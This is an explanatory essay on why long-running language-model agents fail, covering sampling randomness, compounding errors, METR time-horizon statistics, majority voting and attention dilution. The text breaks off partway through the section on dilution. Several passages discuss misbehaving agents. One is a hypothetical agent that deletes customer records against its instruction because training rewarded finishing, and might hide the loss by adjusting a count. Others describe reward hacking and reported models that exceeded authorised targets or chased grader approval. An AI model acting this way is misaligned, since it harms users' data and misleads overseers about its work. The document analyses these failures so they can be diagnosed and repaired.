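# Random Sampling, Limited Attention and Wrong Goals as Causes of Failure in Long-Running AI Agents

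## How long-running agents work and four ways to explain a failure

A language-model agent is a program that puts a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in charge of a task. The model writes a command, the program runs it, and the model works out the next command from the result. People use agents to write software, run experiments and maintain databases, often for hours without supervision. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and the record of a failed attempt rarely makes the reason obvious. The model picks its words partly at random, so some failures may be bad luck. The text it works from also grows with every command, and the model can stop following an instruction near the beginning. Training may have given the agent a goal that differs from what its user wanted, or the task may be too hard for it.

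### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents differ in detail but share this design. The program first assembles a text called the prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, the user's request and a description of the working environment. It converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary (the next section gives the formula).

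Those new tokens form either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One pass through this cycle is a step. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last action. A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps, from dozens to many thousands.

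Codex sends the whole history with every request, so at step 300 the model's only record of step 12 is the text about it that remains in the prompt. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so an instruction from the user stays near the top while later text accumulates below it.

The loop stops when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool request. The loop itself doesn't check that message against the state of the computer, so a model that writes "I added the file" ends its turn whether or not the file exists.

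### When the context fills up

The context is all the text the model can read when it produces the next token, including its own earlier output. Every model has a context window, which Bolin defines as the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call, input and output together. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can exhaust it. *Context Compaction Deep Dive* (2026), a comparison of several coding agents, lists prompts, tool calls, file contents, edits and the model's own reasoning as the things that fill the window. Once a session outgrows the window, performance drops, costs jump and the agent starts to lose track of earlier work.

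Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the context. By step 340, the context holds about 170,000 tokens, of which a one-sentence instruction from the start makes up perhaps twenty.

Developers have two main ways to make room. The first is truncation, which cuts text mechanically, for example by dropping the oldest messages or keeping only part of a long tool output. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, a set of notes comparing five agents, lists truncation of individual items only for Codex; the other four let the history accumulate. The second is summarising, which developers call compaction, and the notes list it for all five agents. The model condenses the history, the program discards the original text, and the run continues from the condensed version.

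Bolin explains that in an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to trigger compaction, and the model then wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now compacts automatically when the token count passes a limit, and what it keeps includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can decode. Someone investigating a failure can read a written summary to see whether it includes the user's warning, but nobody outside OpenAI can directly check the encrypted item for it.

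### Training by reward

A model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on tasks through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program or another model gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the procedure gives every token in an attempt the same weight, proportional to the final score, so it reinforces a reckless step in a successful attempt as much as a careful one.

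Training of this kind needs a score, and some things are much easier to score than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, a test can easily establish that a new database answers queries, but it is harder to test whether the agent took a needless risk along the way. If the risk happened to cause no harm, the score is unaffected. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that the score's designers did not intend.

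### How long a task an agent can finish

The usual yardstick for length is the time horizon of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, then fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. The curve can take the form

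$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours, and an agent may need far less time, or more, to do the same work.

This measure has risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6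 Astra finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The one-week figure is rough. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new task collection are estimates. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was already wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the earlier analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. For a 40-hour week, that means a range of 17 to 92 hours.

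A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work on a live database. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours in the spring of 2026, while Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives about 4 hours for the same model at 80% success. Putting both numbers into the formula gives *β* = 1, so a one-hour task would still fail about one time in seventeen. Both inputs are noisy, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows that the success rate rises gradually as tasks get shorter. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that, by METR's own account, very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, a limitation directly relevant to deletions.

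Agents do much worse on the jobs people give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October agents succeeded at 46% of the company's internal research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore closer to two or three hours than to forty. Success also varied with the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve models. Naam emphasizes the gap between benchmark estimates and real tasks, and finds that at 80% success the time horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-task horizon. Naam acknowledges that some of this difference arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a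 specialist may be up to ten times faster.

These curves don't show why success falls as tasks get longer. It could fall because small random errors accumulate, because old instructions lose influence, or because longer tasks require rarer skills. Length by itself may also be a poor guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

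### One failed run, four explanations

Suppose a company tells an agent to migrate a database to a new system without touching customer records. The work goes well for hours, but at step 340 the agent issues a command that deletes some of the records.

The deletion may have been an unlucky draw. In that case, the model gave nearly all its probability at that step to harmless commands and a little, say one part in two hundred, to the deletion, and sampling happened to pick it. On another try, the records would almost certainly have survived.

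The model may instead have stopped using the instruction. Either the sentence about customer records was 170,000 tokens back and had too little influence on the choice, or a summary at step 200 had left it out.

The failure may instead come from training. If training rewarded finished migrations but not caution, the agent learned to finish, even by deleting the records that blocked the migration. In that case, the agent could see the instruction clearly but overrode it.

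Finally, the agent may have lacked the know-how to foresee that when it deleted an old table of addresses, this particular database would also remove every customer linked to them. A well-meaning junior administrator could have made the same mistake.

The log of the run would look similar in all four cases. Existing classifications don't distinguish the four either, because they mostly sort failures by where they appear. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) groups the findings of 27 papers into six clusters, including errors in tool calls, failures to respect constraints while planning, and degradation as context accumulates. The deletion at step 340 could fit any of those.

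### Why the explanation matters

Each explanation calls for a different repair. If the failure was an unlucky draw, the company can restore a backup and run the agent again, or run several copies and keep a good result. If the agent had stopped using the instruction, it makes more sense to repeat the warning every fifty steps, protect it from being summarised, or split the migration into shorter jobs. If the agent's goal favours finishing, the developer needs to change the rewards in training, which is mostly outside the customer's control. If the agent lacked the know-how, the company needs a better model, or at least needs to give the agent the database's manual.

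The wrong repair can do harm. Suppose the fault is a learned preference for finishing, and the company responds by allowing ten retries and keeping whichever run passes an automatic test that the new database works. Runs that deleted the awkward records may pass more easily. Albayaydh and colleagues found that adding more scaffolding, the software around the model that organises its work, does not consistently improve reliability. This is roughly what one would expect if builders often add scaffolding without knowing which fault they have.

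Denying the agent permission to delete customer records is a safeguard that works whatever the cause. However, Bolin notes that Codex's built-in restrictions cover only the agent's own command-line tool. Tools from other suppliers, which might well include a database connection, have to enforce their own restrictions. Blocking the command also doesn't correct a bad goal, so the agent may look for another way to finish the task.

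The explanations also differ in what they imply for stronger models. Know-how should keep improving, though people will give agents harder jobs as it does. Random slips should become rarer per step, but there are many more chances for one in a run of ten thousand steps than in a short run. Fading instructions are a particular worry in long unsupervised runs, where the only safety instruction may be the one a person gave at the start. A wrong goal is the case in which greater ability can make things worse, because a more capable agent could delete the records and also adjust the count that would have revealed the loss.

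The record so far shows no steady trend on that last point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but on a single test that OpenAI designed itself after a real incident. Two months later, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the successor model very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it, and found that it often strayed beyond its assignment. This is one commentator's impression and not a measurement, but it gives some reason to doubt that the problem disappears as models get smarter.

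The causes can also combine in a single run. Suppose the model would choose to delete the records at step 340 only once in 10,000 draws if it were using the instruction, but a long context has weakened the instruction's influence and raised the chance to one in 50. If the deletion then happens, either a retry from the same point or a reminder of the instruction just before step 340 would very probably have prevented it. A company that tries only the retry will probably see it work and blame bad luck, but its next long migration will carry the same one-in-50 risk.

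## Random sampling and how small errors add up

A figure such as one in 50 comes from a calculation that the model repeats for every token it writes. The network first gives each token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature.

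Suppose that at step 340 of the database migration the model has only three possible next tokens: ARCHIVE with a score of 5, SKIP with 3 and DELETE with 0. At a temperature of 1, their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 169.5, gives probabilities of 87.6%, 11.9% and 0.6%. The sampling software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.876 selects ARCHIVE, one from 0.876 to 0.994 selects SKIP, and anything higher selects DELETE, so a draw of 0.997 would delete the records.

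The chance of DELETE falls to about one in 22,000 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about one in 18 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, and at zero the software simply picks that token.

A command usually takes several tokens. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole output *y* given a prompt *x*:

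$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

In this formula, *T* is the number of tokens. The model is autoregressive, which means that each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, including those the model has just drawn. Once DELETE is in the text, the rest of a valid deletion command may follow with near certainty, so one unlikely draw can lead to the whole command.

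### Other reasons why runs differ

People use "randomness" to mean both the sampler's draw and numerical nondeterminism, which remains at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces numerical nondeterminism to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch is larger or smaller depending on how busy the server is. The server adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so other users' traffic slightly shifts the scores for one user's request.

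When Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip, the result was exactly the same each time. It therefore found it misleading to say, as many do, that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

To see how much the rounding matters, the company asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company used new routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds to do work that otherwise took 26.

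Rounding can swap the top two tokens only when their scores are nearly tied. In the migration example, ARCHIVE leads DELETE by five points, too large a gap for ordinary rounding error to close. A long run contains many near-ties, though. Most are harmless in themselves, like the choice between two names for Feynman's birthplace, but a swap at any of them changes the text that the model reads from then on.

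Models are also sensitive to small changes in the context. The same text gives the same scores for possible next tokens, apart from rounding, but a trivial rewording can change those scores a lot. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* reports asking an early ChatGPT model where the white rook stood on a chessboard. It answered correctly in one of ten tries when the description began "3 empty squares on a8 b8 c8", and in six of ten when it began "three empty squares". Ten tries per wording on an old model is weak evidence, but agents constantly encounter small changes like this, such as search results in a different order or an error message with a new timestamp.

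An agent's results can therefore vary a good deal even at temperature zero, where there is no sampling randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, with ten complete evaluations for each setup. The spread between evaluations never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose, in one case from 0.7% to 1.2%. These numbers are small because each evaluation averages over 500 tasks. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and always got the same result on the other 400, its score would still vary by only about one percentage point.

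*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, attributes the variation between runs to early differences that grow into very different outcomes, especially when a task spans several applications and involves more decisions. Some failures did repeat. The model Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs of an expense-reimbursement task, which *SaaS-Bench* interprets as a sign of a deterministic fault. Three runs can't establish that, because an agent with a 90% chance of failing each run would fail all three 73% of the time.

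### What temperature zero does to errors

In the three-token example, temperature zero prevents the deletion because ARCHIVE has the highest score. If a long context had given DELETE the highest score, temperature zero would make the deletion certain.

The same thing can happen across a set of tasks. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, each of which turns on one choice between two commands. In seven of them, the model gives the right command a probability of 85%, and in the other three, 35%. At a temperature of 1, the agent succeeds in 70% of runs on average, and any of the ten tasks may go either way. At temperature zero, it always succeeds at the seven and never at the three. The average is still 70%, but the variation within each task has disappeared. (The averages match because of the numbers in this example. In general, temperature zero can raise or lower the success rate.)

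Setting the temperature to zero also makes retries less useful, because a failed attempt will fail the same way again unless rounding or a change in the context changes the output. At a temperature of 1, three attempts at one of the hard tasks have a 73% chance of at least one success.

So lowering the temperature is a poor test of whether sampling caused a failure. If failures persist at temperature zero, they may be the same errors, now repeated on every run. Sinha and colleagues had models carry out a supplied plan over many steps and found that temperature did not alter the trends they observed. Sampling is therefore unlikely to have caused those trends, but the result does not explain why the wrong token had a high score.

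### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate:

$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With *p* = 0.99, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. With *p* = 0.999 it is 693, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the horizon about ten times longer. The horizon is much shorter if the agent must succeed more often. With *p* = 0.99, it falls to 10 steps at a 90% success rate. To finish a task of 10,000 steps half the time, an agent must average no more than one fatal error in about 14,400 steps.

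In the migration, only step 340 carried the one-in-200 risk. If every step had carried it, the records would have stayed intact through 340 steps only 18% of the time.

Agents often notice mistakes, however. A program that doesn't run produces an error message, and the model can try again. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *r* the chance that the agent repairs it before it does lasting damage. Only unrepaired errors count, so

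$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1 - r)\bigr)^n$$

With an error rate of *e* = 0.01 per step, a repair rate of *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 100 steps, the agent succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repair. Reducing the error rate to a tenth would have the same effect as repairing nine in ten errors.

This formula still falls to zero in the end, because one error in ten is permanent. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes a different model of repair, in which an agent can go off track at any step and, once off track, has some chance of getting back at every step. If it leaves the track with probability 0.01 and returns with probability 0.1, it will be on track 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1) = 91% of the time in the long run, so making a long task longer does not make it less likely to end well.

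Both models can apply within one migration. The agent can fix a badly written query as long as it is still working, but it can't restore deleted records that have no backup. Even if an agent fixes 99% of its mistakes, the few it can't fix may still determine how often it fails.

### LeCun's argument that long outputs must fail

The formula *p*ⁿ is also the basis of a well-known argument against autoregressive models in general. Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, made it in March 2023 in his opening statement at a public NYU debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), and repeated it in the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially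 as *n* grows. LeCun concluded that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign. According to posts on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can make *e* smaller but denied that it can remove the problem. PPC Land reported that he was still calling these models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025.

The algebra is correct. Miranda points out that the conclusion assumes errors can't be undone, are independent, and are equally likely at every position.

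Whether an error can be undone depends partly on how "error" is defined. LeCun's slide shows the correct answers as a tree of token sequences. If a text leaves the tree only when no continuation could make it right, then errors are unrecoverable by definition. But a model that writes a wrong sum and then corrects it never left the tree, so *e* has to be much smaller than the rate at which models make slips. If *e* instead counts every slip, it may well be 1%, but then many errors are recoverable and the formula no longer applies. The argument sounds strongest when it mixes the two definitions, taking the high error rate from the second and the permanence of errors from the first.

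Theoretical work still assumes that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never bring an output closer to the correct one, and gives the number of failed tests as a possible measure of distance for code. This assumption suits text written in one pass but fits agents badly, because an agent can reopen the file and fix the bug, after which fewer tests fail. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* similarly argues that models can't roll back an early error. Although a model can't erase the token, it can write something after it that changes what happens next.

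LeCun's defenders in the discussion of *Contra LeCun* offer a better reason to expect errors to persist. A model trained only to imitate human text has had few examples of its own kind of mistake. Once it says it has captured a queen that is still on the board, the text it is continuing is unlike anything in its training data, and it is likely to get worse. On this view, fixing the problem would take an impossibly large collection of model mistakes with their corrections. This was a serious objection in 2023, but reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training. It rewards a model's own attempts when they recover from a mistake, which supplies much of the data the defenders thought was impossible to collect.

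Independence matters less than it might seem. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. But the argument can do without it. Let $h_t$ be the chance of a fatal error at token *t* given that none has happened yet. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

holds however the errors depend on each other. The argument needs $h_t$ to stay above some fixed level. If it falls fast enough, even very long outputs can succeed. For example, if $h_t$ is 1% at the first token, half of that at the second, a third at the third and so on, 87% of million-token outputs would be free of fatal errors.

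What happens to $h_t$ is an empirical question. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, measured accuracy on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and list reversal, with about 200,000 prompts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. A constant, independent error rate per output token didn't fit the data well. They had more success with a model in which small inaccuracies in attention (the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens) build up along the sequence and produce a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and a number *q* of directions in which the output can go wrong. For *q* = 2 it simplifies to

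$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where *c* is the length of the task and the *e* is the base of natural logarithms. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. The measured pattern is one of near-perfect performance followed by a steep drop.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely in one case and deviated from the data in others. A variant in which the accumulating inaccuracies are uncorrelated fitted about as well, so the fit doesn't prove the mechanism. The mechanism is still one way accuracy could collapse as length increases, even when sampling isn't the cause.

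Other work suggests that most tokens are close to safe. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the *n* tokens of an output into *k* key tokens, which depend on distant context or outside knowledge, and the rest, which the nearby text largely determines:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

One measurement found that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. At that rate, a 1,000-token output has 90 key tokens. If the error rate is 1% for key tokens and one in 100,000 for the others, the chance that the whole output is correct is about 40%. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, the chance would be about one in 23,000.

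This is a large improvement, but the decay is still exponential if key tokens remain 9% of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, perhaps up to a ceiling, which would avoid exponential decay. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities on one benchmark. The hypothesis seems more plausible for an essay on one theme than for an agent, which could choose wrongly at each new command.

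Errors could also become more frequent as a run goes on. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple process in which every earlier error in the context raises the chance of another. If the base rate is $\bar q$ and the strength of the effect is *c*, the error rate at step *t* is roughly $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$. With a base rate of 0.1% and *c* = 0.01, an agent would make about 2.8 errors in 340 steps on average, compared with 0.34 if the error rate stayed constant. These values are invented, because the paper doesn't fit the formula to data.

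When one error makes others more likely, the chance of a perfect run stays the same, because the effect begins only after the first error. It matters for runs that could have recovered, since the additional errors make repair harder.

Even so, LeCun's conclusion does not hold as a general law. Agents now regularly finish tasks that take a person a working day. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens in such a task and succeeds half the time, its average rate of fatal errors is at most about one in 72,000 tokens. A defender can always reply that *e* was smaller than expected. Because *e* can be adjusted to fit any single result, the formula can only be tested by measuring how the success rate changes across many output lengths.

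### Hazard rates in METR's data

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked at that shape in METR's results. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, survival falls exponentially, as with radioactive atoms, and each agent has a half-life *h*:

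$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds 50% of the time at one day's work succeeds 25% of the time at two. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

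Ord found that the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic one, with one parameter instead of two. The natural interpretation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any of them fails the task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. Humans succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% on 12-hour tasks if their success rate also follows an exponential curve, but their actual rate was above 20%.

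In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter *k* for how the hazard changes. In terms of the half-life it can take the form

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard is constant when the extra parameter equals 1 and falls with time when it is lower. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Adding a parameter always improves the fit, so the better fit alone proved little. The result persuaded Ord because the value for every model was significantly below 1.

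The table applies these values to an imaginary agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | Success at 6 minutes | Success at 8 hours | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | 93% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| Human (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |

A lower *k* means a higher success rate on long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. The final column gives absurd values for humans, which shows the risk of extrapolating any of these curves far beyond the data. According to Ord, METR's logistic curve fits only slightly better than the Weibull curve, yet the 99% horizon is twenty times shorter on the Weibull. Modelling also affects estimates in the middle of the range. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to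 20%.

In Hamilton's fit, newer models have a lower hazard at all lengths but much the same *k*, so the progress has come from fewer failures overall, with little change in the shape of the decline.

A declining hazard here means that, as tasks get longer, success falls more slowly than an exponential would predict. The horizon reflects human working time, not how long an agent runs, as METR stressed in January. The data therefore can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because they don't compare the same agent at step 50 and step 500.

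### Why a mixture of tasks has a falling hazard

The hazard pooled across tasks can decline even if no agent ever becomes safer, as Ord pointed out in the original paper. Suppose half of a set of tasks are easy, with a constant 0.1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 2%. At the first step, the pooled hazard is 1.05%. By step 100, about 90% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, but only 13% of those on hard tasks. Most of the remaining runs are therefore on easy tasks, and the pooled hazard has fallen to 0.34%. By step 300 it is about 0.11%.

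Pooled success in this example is 52% at 100 steps and 37% at 300. The Weibull curve through those two points has a *k* of 0.37, the same as Hamilton's figure for humans. The match is a coincidence, but the example shows that mixing two kinds of task, each with a constant hazard, can produce a value that low.

Differences in difficulty also make the term "horizon" ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates 80% success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from 80% success on a task picked at random. In the two-group example, the 80% horizon is 50 steps for a task with a hazard midway between the groups (on a logarithmic scale) and 23 steps for a task picked at random.

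Mixing constant hazards can only make the pooled hazard fall or stay level, so a rising hazard would be more informative. The plateau followed by a steep drop in Raju and Netrapalli's data is an example of a rising hazard, though their tasks are far simpler than METR's.

An exponential curve is just as ambiguous about causes. Suppose that sampling never matters, but that each subtask has a 1% chance of needing a skill the agent lacks. The agent then has all the skills needed for a 100-subtask task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. An agent that has every skill but fails each subtask at random 1% of the time has the same average success rate, and its curve is identical. The agent that fails at random has a 37% chance on every attempt at any such task, so with enough retries it will complete all of them. The agent that lacks skills always succeeds at 37% of the tasks and never at the rest.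 Telling the two apart requires repeated runs of the same task, because a curve of average success against length doesn't show whether the same tasks fail every time.

### A million steps with a vote at each one

If errors are independent slips, repetition should remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. In earlier work that the paper cites, leading models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

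Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. The system sampled several answers and accepted one when it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability *p* and faces a single rival, it wins with probability

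$$P(\text{correct move}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

and a task of *s* moves succeeds with that probability raised to the power *s*. Take an error rate of one in a thousand, the order of magnitude in the experiment. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves is effectively zero. A lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even far longer tasks stay affordable. The team used a lead of three and the system finished the puzzle without an error.

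The first vote at each step used temperature zero and the others used 0.1, so there was very little deliberate randomness. Even so, errors mostly did not recur at the same steps. In a preliminary test, two runs over the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common. At one error per thousand steps, each run would contain about ten errors, and if a fixed set of hard steps had caused them, both runs would have had the same errors.

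The errors were not fully independent, however. Over the million steps, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence predicts, especially when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had become confused and was reasoning in circles. The system therefore discarded answers that were too long or malformed and sampled again, which removed many of the shared errors. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model misread the order of a list and mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk. Nobody knows why that position was so much harder than the others.

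Voting works only if the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. If the correct answer has a 40% probability and a single rival has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the correct answer's chance of winning to 23%. Arbuzov and colleagues likewise argue that voting on whole answers helps with reasoning slips, which differ from sample to sample, but not with missing knowledge, which produces the same wrong answer every time.

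The puzzle was unusually well suited to the method. The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model never had to plan. A short list of disks described everything relevant about earlier moves. Every step had one correct answer in a fixed format, so the program could count matching votes. All steps were about equally hard. The vote also took place before the move, so a wrong answer cost only a little money.

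Splitting the task made votes possible, but it also gave each call a fresh, short prompt without the long context or the record of earlier mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same kind of splitting on the Towers of Hanoi and a similar puzzle with checkers, and describes it as a way to eliminate errors that build up through the context. The million-step result therefore doesn't show how much of the usual failure after 63 moves comes from sampling. Sinha and colleagues, who let the history accumulate, found that voting helped little.

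A migration agent could also take a vote before each command. If the deletion at step 340 had a probability of one in 200, requiring a lead of three votes would reduce that to less than one in seven million. But if the model had lost the instruction, or had learned to value finishing over caution, the deletion might have a probability of 60%, and the same vote would raise that to 77%.

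## Limited attention over a long context

At step 340 of the migration, the sentence about customer records is still in the context, unless a summary has left it out, but the model may not use it. A language model draws on its context by taking weighted averages over the tokens in it. The weights add up to one, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others.

### How attention works

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention head, the basic unit of the mechanism, computes three more vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what the current position needs, the key encodes what a token has to offer, and the value holds the information itself. The head compares the query at the current position with the key of every token up to that point. The score of token *i* is

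$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $q \cdot k_i$ is the dot product (multiply the numbers pair by pair and add the results) and *m* is the number of entries in each vector. The head then turns the scores into weights with the same softmax function that the model uses to choose its next token:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Finally, it multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up. Later layers of the network work with the result.

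Suppose the query is (4, 0, 2, 0), the key of the word "customer" is (3, 1, 2, 5) and the key of the word "the" is (0, 3, 0, 1). The dot products are 16 and 0. Dividing by the square root of 4 gives scores of 8 and 0. If these were the only two tokens in the context, "customer" would get 99.97% of the weight.

### Dilution

Now suppose the context has *n* tokens, one of which is relevant and scores *d* points more than each of the others. If the others all have the same score, the weight of the relevant token is

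$$w = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1}$$

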